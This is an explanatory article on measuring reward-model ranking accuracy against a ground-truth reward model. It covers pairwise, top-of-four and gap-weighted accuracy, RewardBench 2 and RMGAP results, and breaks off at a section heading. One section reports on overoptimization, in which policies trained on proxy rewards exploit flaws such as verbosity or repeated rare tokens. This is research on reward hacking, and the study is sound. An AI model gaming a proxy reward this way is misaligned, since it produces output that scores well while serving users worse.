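# Ranking accuracy for reward models: how it is measured against a ground-truth reward model, and why variants of it disagree

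## Reward models, preference pairs and the stand-in for the truth

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to express how good the response is. Developers use reward models to train language models toward qualities that they cannot write down as a rule, such as helpfulness. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to human judgments about responses, or choose a publicly available one, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

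A bad reward model spoils the second step, which is expensive, so developers want to judge the reward model beforehand. Most use ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the reward model gives the better response the higher score. Checking whether this is a sound test requires an independent way of knowing which response is better, and preferably by how much, and human annotators can supply only part of that information.

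### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model's final layer outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with one that outputs a single number, then train the network further on preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as better.

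The marks are choices and the network puts out scores, so training needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. The popular one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

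where $r$ is the score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores make the choice a coin flip. A lead of one point gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

Training uses this formula to fit the scores to known preferences. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the penalty is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. This is about 0.13 if the winner scores two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores two points below. Each update changes the network's weights to reduce the penalty, which raises winners' scores relative to losers'.

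The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores of 3 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 103 and 101. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that two reward functions imply the same preferences if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. The data therefore identify only score differences within a prompt, and a score of 4.2 for an answer about tax law and 1.3 for a poem do not show that the tax answer is better. This does not harm the later training of the language model, because reward functions that differ in this way have the same best policy under the standard training objective, but it matters when comparing the scores of two reward models.

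### Two ways to use the scores

In this literature, the language model that developers want to improve is called the policy. The simplest way to improve its answers is best-of-n selection, which samples n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so all the extra computation happens when the policy answers a prompt.

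Policy-gradient training changes the weights. A method of this family (PPO, RLOO and GRPO are the common ones) samples responses from the current policy, scores them, and makes responses with above-average scores more probable and those with below-average scores less so. Then it samples again from the changed policy, and so on for thousands of steps. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting point, so that the quantity to maximize becomes

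$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy at the start of training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

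KL also roughly measures how much optimization has been applied. For best-of-n, researchers calculate it as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Increasing KL this way quickly takes a lot of compute. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports roughly 700 GPU hours to generate and score 12,500 responses for each of 1,000 prompts.

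In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) worked out the largest reward gain that any method could achieve for a given KL and compared real methods with it on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit, while the policy-gradient methods PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. Policy gradient remains attractive because most of its computation happens during training, and the finished policy then needs only one sample per answer. But the difference is a reason to be careful, because a reward model that picks well from a fixed batch of responses has not yet been tested on a policy that keeps moving toward whatever the model scores highly.

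### Why a second reward model plays the ground truth

A preference pair records which of two responses an annotator preferred, but not by how much. An annotator may pick response A over response B because A seemed slightly clearer or because B seemed dangerous, and the label is the same in both cases.

In principle, one could recover the margin by asking many people about the same pair and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to their votes. But Coste and colleagues put the usual agreement rate between annotators at 60 to 75%, and telling a 60% preference from an even split takes roughly a hundred votes on that one pair. Human judgment is also poorly suited to measuring how good the policy has become, because people would have to judge new responses from every new policy and every checkpoint along the way.

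Researchers can't access the reward function behind human preferences, so they use a second reward model and treat its scores as correct (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*). This second model is called the ground-truth reward model (many papers say "gold" or "golden"), and the reward model being evaluated is called the proxy. The ground-truth model can score any response, so researchers can calculate the exact difference between two responses' scores, label as many pairs as they like, and track a policy's average ground-truth reward during training.

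The ground-truth reward model is called that because the experiment treats its scores as correct. It is still a trained network that makes mistakes, and using a different network as the ground truth can change which proxy scores best.

### The origin of the set-up, and overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, established the setup that later studies copy. The OpenAI researchers used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an early instruction-following system, as the ground truth. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the ground-truth model labelled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because the scores have no natural zero, they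 shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the proxies' scores, because noise-free labels don't show how confident a proxy should be.

Then they optimized policies against the proxies, using best-of-n and PPO. The proxy score kept rising, while the ground-truth score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. A policy is overoptimized once further gains in the proxy score come with losses in the ground-truth score that the proxy was meant to approximate.

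With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, two short formulas fit the ground-truth reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how steeply the reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. Each method has its own values for both. For best-of-n, the curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles the maximum reward for a given $\alpha$. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000.

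A simple model of noise in the proxy does not explain why the true reward falls rather than levelling off. Suppose that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent random noise, and that both follow a normal distribution. Picking the highest proxy score then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the two have equal variance, half of every gain on the proxy is real, so the true reward never goes down. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, and they mainly suspect that the policy drifts toward responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy may keep rewarding length where extra length has stopped helping. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* mentions verbose, confident-sounding answers and the repetition of rare tokens as typical symptoms.

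The evidence that a KL penalty prevents overoptimization is mixed. In the original experiments, it had the same effect as stopping training early: the policy moved less far from its starting point, but the ground-truth reward at a given distance stayed the same. Coste and colleagues rebuilt the set-up from open models, with a 7-billion-parameter ground-truth reward model, and also corrupted 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. They found that a penalty alone could eliminate overoptimization, but only if it was large enough to reduce performance considerably. Training five proxy reward models and combining their scores cautiously, for instance by taking the lowest, worked better and needed only a small penalty under PPO.

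Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same set-up with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, to test how much the number of training comparisons matters. Their ground-truth model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest ground-truth reward each could deliver under best-of-n. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root by only about 40%. The pattern held when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed about a third of them. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth, because a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest proxy.

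Gao and colleagues acknowledged that human labels can fail to capture what people want, and that their experiment cannot show this error because it starts from a model's labels. They also warned that reward models correlate with one another. A proxy and a ground truth built from similar language models may well share errors, which would make the proxy look better in the experiment than it would with people.

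### From one proxy to many

The early experiments mostly varied one property of a proxy, such as its size or the amount of its training data, and tested how far a policy could safely be optimized against it. A developer more often has to choose among finished reward models. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) reproduce that situation in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They took 13 reward models as proxies, trained each of four small language models against every proxy, and measured the gain with a single ground-truth reward model, ArmoRM. In the 2022 experiments of Gao and colleagues, the proxies learned from the ground truth's own labels, so any disagreement was the proxy's error by construction. When the proxies are finished reward models from elsewhere, a disagreement may just as well be the ground truth's error.

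An experiment like this orders the same proxies twice, once by an easily computed score on fixed test data and once by the ground-truth reward that the trained policies gained. Rank correlation measures how well the two orderings agree, from 1 for identical orderings to -1 for exactly reversed ones. If the test score orders three proxies A, B, C and the ground-truth reward orders them A, C, B, then two of the three pairs are in the same order and one is not, so Kendall's coefficient is (2 - 1)/3 = 0.33. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the squared differences in rank, is 0.5.

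There is some reason to doubt in advance that the order of responses alone could settle the matter. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, if a policy maximizes the penalized objective perfectly, its ground-truth gain on a prompt equals a covariance over the starting policy's responses:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Cov}\left(r_{\text{true}},\; \frac{e^{r_{\text{proxy}}/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r_{\text{proxy}}/\lambda}\big]}\right)$$

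This expression depends on the sizes of the proxy's scores and of the true rewards, and on the probability that the starting policy produces each response. Plain ranking accuracy uses none of these and only counts correct orderings. It might still be a good enough guide, because real training is far from perfect maximization, and it has the great practical advantage of needing only labels. A developer with several proxies and one ground truth has to decide which measure to use to pick the best proxy.

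## Ranking accuracy on pairs and on larger sets

Published versions of ranking accuracy differ in how they treat ties, how many responses they compare at once and how they average over prompts. Each choice can change which reward model scores highest.

### Accuracy on pairs

Take one prompt $x$ and a source $\mathcal{D}$ of response pairs. Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a proxy $r_P$ against a ground truth $r_G$ as

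$$\mathrm{acc}_x(r_P) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\operatorname{sign}(r_P(x,y)-r_P(x,y')) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sign function returns 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A pair counts as correct when both models score the same response higher. Random scores get 50% of pairs right on average.

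The sign function is zero for a tie, so a tie in the proxy's scores counts as correct only if the ground truth ties the same two responses. *Ties Matter* (2023) argued for the same rule in evaluating machine-translation metrics. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, give half credit when only one of the proxy and the ground truth has a tie. If the ground truth has no ties, a proxy that gives every response the same score gets 0% under the first rule and 50% under the second.

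Razin and colleagues compute an accuracy for each prompt and take the mean. Pooling all pairs instead gives more weight to prompts with more responses, since k responses form k(k - 1)/2 pairs. Suppose a proxy ranks all six pairs correctly on a prompt with four responses and gets the only pair wrong on a prompt with two. Pooling gives an accuracy of 6/7, or 86%, while averaging over prompts gives 50%.

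If the test set contains every pair of a prompt's responses and neither model has ties, accuracy is Kendall's coefficient on a different scale. Without ties, the share of pairs in the opposite order is one minus the accuracy, so the coefficient is

$$\tau = \mathrm{acc} - (1 - \mathrm{acc}) = 2\,\mathrm{acc} - 1$$

as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives for translation metrics. An accuracy of 75%, which may sound high, is a rank correlation of 0.5. The identity does not hold on benchmarks that compare one preferred response with each of the others, because those leave out the pairs among the others.

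### One preferred response against several

Shang and colleagues use a definition that covers larger sets. Each test example consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and $K$ dispreferred responses $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$, all of which have a lower ground-truth reward than $y^+$. Over a set $\mathcal{S}$ of such examples,

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r_P;\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{\mathcal{S}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_{k} r_P(x,y_k^-) < r_P(x,y^+)\Big]$$

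The proxy is correct only if it scores the preferred response strictly above all $K$ others, so a tie for first place is an error. With $K = 1$ this is pair accuracy, except that ties count as errors, and with $K = 3$ it is top-of-four accuracy. Benchmarks often call this "best-of-N accuracy", although it only checks whether the proxy picks the preferred response, not how good the selected response is.

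Random scores put the preferred response first with probability $1/(K+1)$, which is 25% for four responses. This is higher than the 12.5% chance of winning three independent coin flips because all three comparisons use the preferred response's score. When that score happens to be high, the preferred response tends to win all three.

Pair accuracy does not determine top-of-four accuracy. Let $p$ be the share of comparisons between the preferred response and a dispreferred one in which the proxy scores the preferred response higher. Top-of-four accuracy equals $p$ if the errors are concentrated, so that the proxy gets all three comparisons wrong on some prompts and none wrong on the rest. It can be as low as $3p - 2$ if the errors are spread out, with at most one per prompt. A proxy with 70% pair accuracy could therefore rank the preferred response first on anywhere from 10% to 70% of prompts.

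### An example with four responses

Suppose four responses to one prompt have ground-truth rewards $y_1 = 1.0$, $y_2 = 0.9$, $y_3 = 0.8$ and $y_4 = 0.0$. The first three are nearly equal, and the fourth is bad. Proxy A orders them $y_3, y_2, y_1, y_4$ from best to worst, and proxy B orders them $y_1, y_2, y_4, y_3$.

| Pair | Ground-truth rewards | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1, y_2$ | 1.0 and 0.9 | wrong | right |
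| $y_1, y_3$ | 1.0 and 0.8 | wrong | right |
| $y_1, y_4$ | 1.0 and 0.0 | right | right |
| $y_2, y_3$ | 0.9 and 0.8 | wrong | right |
| $y_2, y_4$ | 0.9 and 0.0 | right | right |
| $y_3, y_4$ | 0.8 and 0.0 | right | wrong |
| Pair accuracy | | 3/6 | 5/6 |
| Top-of-four | | wrong | right |

B scores higher on both measures. Its Kendall coefficient is 0.67, while A's is 0, the value expected from random scores. But A always ranks the worthless response below the good ones and makes errors only among responses that hardly differ, whereas B's one error is to rank the worthless response above a good one.

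Whether that mistake matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. If the developer samples all four responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the reward is 1.0 with B and 0.8 with A. If the developer instead draws two of the four at random and keeps the higher-scoring one, the average reward is 0.87 with A and 0.80 with B, because the two drawn are sometimes $y_3$ and $y_4$. A also comes out ahead when each pair is weighted by its reward gap.

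Top-of-four accuracy also misses some differences between rankings. A would still score zero if it had chosen $y_4$ instead of $y_3$, and B's mistake does not affect its score because the mistake is below first place.

### What an ordering leaves out

The accuracies in the example would be the same even if the rewards were very different. If the ground-truth rewards were 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, A would still get 3/6 and B 5/6, but the response A ranks highest would be nearly as bad as the worst one.

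Applying a strictly increasing function $f$ to a model's scores leaves the accuracy unchanged, because $f(a) > f(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so every sign in the definition stays the same. This is true for both the proxy's scores and the ground truth's, and the function can differ from prompt to prompt. Accuracy therefore does not depend on the size of the reward gap or the scale of the proxy's scores. Pair accuracy also does not depend on where in the quality range an error falls, so swapping the two best responses lowers it as much as swapping the two worst.

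Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so preference labels are enough to compute it, which Shang and colleagues consider a main reason for its adoption. A strict annotator and a lenient one can contribute to the same test set. We can also directly compare a reward model whose scores run from -20 to 5 with one whose scores run from 0 to 1. Squared error, the obvious alternative, would penalize a proxy whose scores were exactly 100 times the true reward, even though it would choose the same responses as the ground truth.

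Some researchers think a reward model only needs to get the ordering right. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a proxy used to optimize responses needs to match the true reward only up to an increasing transformation. Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a meaningful numerical reward exists when people supply only comparisons. They prove that, for a single prompt, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves an optimal win rate if the pairwise error is small on responses sampled from the starting policy. The win rate is the probability that the ground truth prefers the selected response to a fresh sample from the starting policy, with ties counting half.

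That result supports using ranking accuracy for best-of-n, but it depends on also measuring success by wins. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss of average reward, since one rare mistake can involve an enormous gap in reward. People who label pairs may have no agreed number for that gap, but a ground-truth reward model provides one, so discarding it in an experiment with such a model needs a justification.

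Policy-gradient training gives a separate reason for caution, because it depends on the sizes of the proxy's scores as well as their order. In the penalized objective, doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. Normalizing the scores can correct for overall scale, but it cannot restore distinctions that the proxy barely makes. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when a proxy gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the policy is likely to produce. In a simplified setting, they show that training on a perfectly accurate proxy can raise the ground-truth reward arbitrarily slowly, while training on an almost completely inaccurate one raises it much faster. Their example is extreme, but it shows that higher accuracy does not guarantee faster improvement.

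### How RewardBench 2 scores reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measures top-of-four accuracy in five domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety and focus (staying on the question). Each prompt comes with one correct response and three incorrect ones. Malik and colleagues chose four responses over two partly because the lower chance level makes it easier to tell weak models from random guessing.

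The benchmark also evaluates general language models as judges, asking them either to pick the best of the four responses or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. Ratings produce many ties, so the benchmark gives partial credit when the correct response ties for first place: 0.5 for a two-way tie, 0.33 for a three-way tie, and 0.25 for a four-way tie. A judge that rates every response 7 therefore scores 25%, the chance level. Across all types of model, though, fractional scores are uncommon, making up about 2% of the rows in the item-level results on Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 systems.

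The sixth domain, Ties, contains questions with several equally valid answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score combines two conditions. Every correct answer must score above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose a reward model gives three correct answers 5.0, 4.6 and 4.1, and gives the best incorrect answer 3.5. It meets the first condition, but its margin of 0.6 is smaller than its spread of 0.9, so it fails the second.

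Unlike accuracy, the margin condition depends on the sizes of the scores. Passing the four scores above through the logistic function keeps their order but shrinks the spread to 0.010 and the margin only to 0.013, so the reward model now passes. Its dependence on score sizes makes the condition informative about training, where an arbitrary preference for "red" over "green" would push the policy toward giving the same answer every time. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore have different RewardBench 2 scores.

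The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six domains, which range in size from 102 prompts for Ties to 495 for focus. Each of the 160 instruction-following prompts therefore counts about three times as much as each focus prompt. In the published results, the general language model Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 79.5, ahead of the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B at 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, the same domain scores would put Skywork ahead, 84.4 to 80.4, because it is stronger in the large focus domain and weaker in the small instruction-following and mathematics domains. Both averages are valid, but a developer whose users mostly ask one kind of question would learn more from that domain's score.

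### Where pairwise and top-of-four orders differ

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, report pairwise and top-of-four accuracy for the same 24 model configurations on the same responses, so the two rankings of the configurations can be compared directly. For each of 1,097 test items, language models wrote four responses to one request in different styles, such as a terse formal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, language models then wrote a prompt that makes it the right choice among the four, and two paraphrases of that prompt. The correct response is the one that fits the need stated in the prompt, so a response that is correct for one prompt is incorrect for another.

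Two configurations give a check on the chance levels. The reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores 50.0% on pairs and 25.2% on top-of-four, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, when asked to rank the four responses, scores 50.1% and 24.9%. Across all 24 configurations the two orders are similar, but close neighbours sometimes change places:

| Domain | Model | Pairwise accuracy (%) | Top-of-four accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
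| All four, averaged | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97 | 49.16 |
| All four, averaged | Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77 | 49.27 |
| Chat | InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.61 | 39.27 |
| Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, ranking all four | 60.75 | 40.53 |
| Chat | Qwen2.5-7B, EndoRM | 60.75 | 36.86 |
| Reasoning | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61.88 | 37.11 |
| Reasoning | InternLM2-7B-Reward | 61.22 | 38.30 |

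EndoRM scores a response by the probability that the language model assigns to its words. On Chat, it matches the ranking method's accuracy on pairs but picks the right response from the full set almost four points less often, because its errors are spread over more prompts. On prompts where it misses the right response, EndoRM still wins an average of 1.14 of the three comparisons, while the ranking method wins 1.02.

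These reversals are small. Qwen3-235B's 0.11-point lead is not enough to base a choice on, and the Chat and Reasoning results come from only 397 and 225 sets of responses, so differences of one or two points might disappear in a new sample. Still, the reversals show that the two metrics can favor different candidates when the candidates are close, which is when a developer most needs a metric to choose between them.

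Ties have a much larger effect. RMGAP counts a comparison as correct only if the right response scores strictly higher, so a tie earns no credit. When asked to rate each response from 1 to 10, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 30.0% on pairs and 9.6% on top-of-four, both far below chance, probably because it often gives several responses the same rating. The evaluation also fills in a 5 when it cannot extract a rating after three attempts, which creates more ties. Under RewardBench 2's rule, the same ratings would earn partial credit.

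*DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tests 19 models on long research reports, shows a larger reversal. GPT-4.1 is best on pairs, with 91.9% against 81.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On sets of three, Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the best report 91.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 only 60.1%, where chance is 33%. The reversal is too large to be sampling noise, but the format may not be the cause. The 160 pairs and 138 triplets are separate test sets, and a judge has much more text to process when it compares three long reports. Some of the labels are also based on scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is in the same model family as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

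Liu and colleagues also report full-ranking accuracy, which counts a set as correct only if the whole order is right. A random order has a 1 in 6 chance of being right for three reports and 1 in 24 for four. On sets of four, Gemini 2.5 Flash finds the best report 81% of the time but orders all four correctly 31% of the time. There are only 33 sets of four, so each set changes the accuracy by three percentage points.

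RMGAP's third metric, ranking consistency, is the share of cases in which a model ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt. It uses no ground truth. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B achieves 58% and Qwen3-235B 16%, although their accuracies are almost equal. Zhou and Li attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of producing a full ranking in one pass. Their procedure also shuffles the responses before showing them to a model that ranks all four together, so the order of presentation may cause some of the inconsistency.

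Consistency cannot replace accuracy, since a proxy that always preferred the longest response would be perfectly consistent. Two models trained with direct preference optimization are about as consistent as the Skywork model, at 56% and 59%, but rank only about 55% of pairs correctly. Consistency is most useful for choosing between models with similar accuracy, such as Skywork and Qwen3-235B, because a developer who picks the less consistent one will get rewards that change with the wording of the prompt.

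## Weighting pairs by the ground-truth reward gap

Plain ranking accuracy counts each misordered pair as one error, whether the two responses are almost equally good or one of them is dangerous. A ground-truth reward model gives the difference in reward for every pair, so researchers can weight each error in proportion to that difference.

### Definition and example

Let $g_i$ be the reward gap of pair $i$, meaning the absolute difference between the ground-truth rewards of its two responses. Gap-weighted accuracy is the sum of the gaps of the correctly ranked pairs, divided by the sum of all gaps:

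$$\mathrm{GAcc} = \frac{\sum_i g_i\,c_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the proxy ranks the pair correctly, 0 if it ranks the pair wrongly, and ½ if it gives both responses the same score. Pairs with equal ground-truth rewards have a gap of zero, so they don't affect the result. Random proxy scores still give 50% on average.

In the earlier example, four responses have ground-truth rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.0, and the six gaps add up to 3.1. Proxy A reverses the order of the three good responses but puts the worthless one last. Its errors have gaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so it scores 2.7/3.1 = 0.87. Proxy B makes one error, ranking the worthless response above the third-best, but that pair has a gap of 0.8, so B scores 2.3/3.1 = 0.74. Weighting therefore ranks A above B, whereas plain accuracy ranks B higher, with 5/6 to A's 3/6.

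Reward gaps also appear as weights in training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, train networks on tasks such as the orienteering problem, where a route must collect as much prize value as possible within a travel limit. Standard preference training tells the network only which of two candidate routes is better, so a difference of 0.01 in reward has the same influence as a difference of 10. They multiply each pair's loss by

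$$\omega_i = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{g_i}{\bar g}$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gap in the batch and $\lambda$ sets how much the gap matters. The weighted loss consistently did better than the unweighted one on the four kinds of problem they tested.

If these weights were used for evaluation, with $\bar g$ averaged over the whole test set, they would give a weighted average of the two accuracies, $(\mathrm{Acc} + \lambda\,\mathrm{GAcc})/(1+\lambda)$. In the four-response example, A scores higher than B only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.6, so a developer who chose $\lambda = 1$ as a compromise would still pick B.

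Zhang and colleagues motivate their weights partly by a similarity to policy gradient. One can write a policy-gradient update as a sum over pairs of responses, where each pair raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one in proportion to their reward gap. They add that this similarity does not prove that weighting leads to higher reward. When a policy is trained on a proxy reward model, the gaps in the update are also the proxy's rather than the ground truth's. Gap-weighted accuracy uses the size of the ground truth's gaps but only the order of the proxy's scores, so it cannot detect a proxy that ranks well but gives the policy's likely responses such similar scores that training is slow.

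### What the weighted score measures

Gap-weighted accuracy has an exact interpretation in terms of choosing between responses. Suppose a developer keeps the response in each test pair that the proxy scores higher. Let $m_i$ be the average ground-truth reward of the two responses in pair $i$. A correct choice yields $m_i + g_i/2$, a wrong one yields $m_i - g_i/2$, and a coin flip yields $m_i$ on average.

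Write $C$ for the summed gaps of the correctly ranked pairs and $W$ for those of the wrongly ranked pairs. Over all pairs, the proxy gains $(C - W)/2$ compared with flipping coins. The ground truth itself would always choose correctly and gain $(C + W)/2$. The proxy's share of the possible gain is therefore

$$\frac{C-W}{C+W} = \frac{2C}{C+W} - 1 = 2\,\mathrm{GAcc} - 1$$

This quantity is 0.74 for A and 0.48 for B, so A achieves about three quarters of the available improvement and B about half. Statisticians call it the Gini correlation when it is computed over the responses to a single prompt.

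The proof assumes nothing about the proxy's errors, but it applies only to the pairs in the test set. If each pair consists of two independent samples from the policy, the result is the share of the policy's best-of-2 gain that the developer would get. If the responses come from a benchmark that sampled other models, the result describes selection among those models' responses, which may differ from the policy's.

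Plain accuracy also has a best-of-2 interpretation, which helps to explain where the two metrics part ways. Wen and colleagues define a best-of-5 score for prompts with five responses each:

$$\frac{r_G(\text{response the proxy picks}) - \text{mean of } r_G}{\text{maximum of } r_G - \text{mean of } r_G}$$

They compute this fraction for each prompt and then average. With two responses instead of five, the fraction is 1 for a correct choice and -1 for a wrong one, however large the gap, so its average is $2\,\mathrm{Acc} - 1$. Dividing by the possible gain on each pair before averaging therefore gives plain accuracy, up to this rescaling. Gap-weighted accuracy sums the gains first and then divides by the total possible gain, so pairs with larger gaps have more influence.

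Neither reading carries over to larger draws. If the developer samples several of the four example responses, without repeats, and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, the shares of the possible gain are as follows:

| Responses drawn | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 48% |
| 3 | 50% | 100% |
| 4 | 38% | 100% |

B confuses only the two worst responses, so its error cannot affect the choice once the draw includes a third response. A's errors are among the best responses, and they matter more as the draw grows. A developer who plans to use best-of-16 should therefore not rely on gap-weighted accuracy to choose between A and B. A more direct method would be to score sixteen responses per prompt with the ground truth and calculate the gain, as the best-of-5 score does for five.

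### When errors are independent of quality

A and B make very different kinds of error. To estimate how often the two metrics disagree, it helps to start with a model in which all proxies err in the same way. Wen and colleagues analyse the earlier model of a proxy with independent noise, $r_P = r_G + z$, in which the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. Plain accuracy in this model has a closed form that depends only on the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and truth, but they express it as an integral and solve it numerically because they consider it too complex to solve analytically.

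Take two responses, and look at the difference in their true rewards and the difference in their proxy scores. These differences are also normally distributed, and their correlation is also $\rho$. After rescaling, one can picture them as the projections of a random point in the plane onto two lines that meet at an angle $\theta$, with $\cos\theta = \rho$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two projections have opposite signs, meaning that the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, when the point lies in either of two wedges of angle $\theta$. The probability of this is $2\theta/2\pi = \theta/\pi$, so

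$$\mathrm{Acc} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

Gap-weighted accuracy is simpler. For standardized normal variables, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score $s$ is $\rho s$. Choosing the response with the higher proxy score therefore gains, on average, $\rho$ times what choosing by the truth would gain. Setting $2\,\mathrm{GAcc} - 1 = \rho$ gives

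$$\mathrm{GAcc} = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

| Correlation $\rho$ | Plain accuracy | Gap-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.71 (noise as variable as the true reward) | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.995 |

The weighted score is higher because errors are rarer on large gaps. When the noise and the true reward both have a standard deviation of 1, the proxy ranks 64% of pairs correctly at a gap of 0.5, 76% at a gap of 1 and 98% at a gap of 3. Independent noise would produce a weighted score of 0.85 for a proxy with a plain score of 0.75, so these scores don't show that the proxy is unusually good at avoiding errors on large gaps. Only a lower weighted score would suggest that the proxy has particular trouble with them.

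Wen and colleagues also calculate the fraction of the proxy's apparent gain that is real, and their result equals $\rho^2$. When the noise is as variable as the true reward, $\rho = 0.71$, so this fraction is the one half mentioned earlier. The policy still gets a fraction $\rho$, or 71%, of the improvement that optimizing the true reward would have brought.

Both accuracies rise with $\rho$, so in this model they always rank proxies in the same order. The number of responses drawn doesn't change that order, because the argument that gave a share of $\rho$ for best-of-2 gives the same share for best-of-n at any n. If all reward models behaved like this, plain accuracy would be enough for choosing among them, and gap weights would change the accuracy values but not the ranking.

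The metrics can disagree only if the proxies differ in where they make errors. One proxy might judge style slightly less accurately than its rivals but reliably detect dangerous advice, while another judges style well but misses dangerous advice. There is evidence that real proxies depart from the simple model. When Wen and colleagues compared their theoretical curve with best-of-n results, some proxies lay far from it, and they suspect that the errors include more than independent noise.

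### The scale of the ground truth

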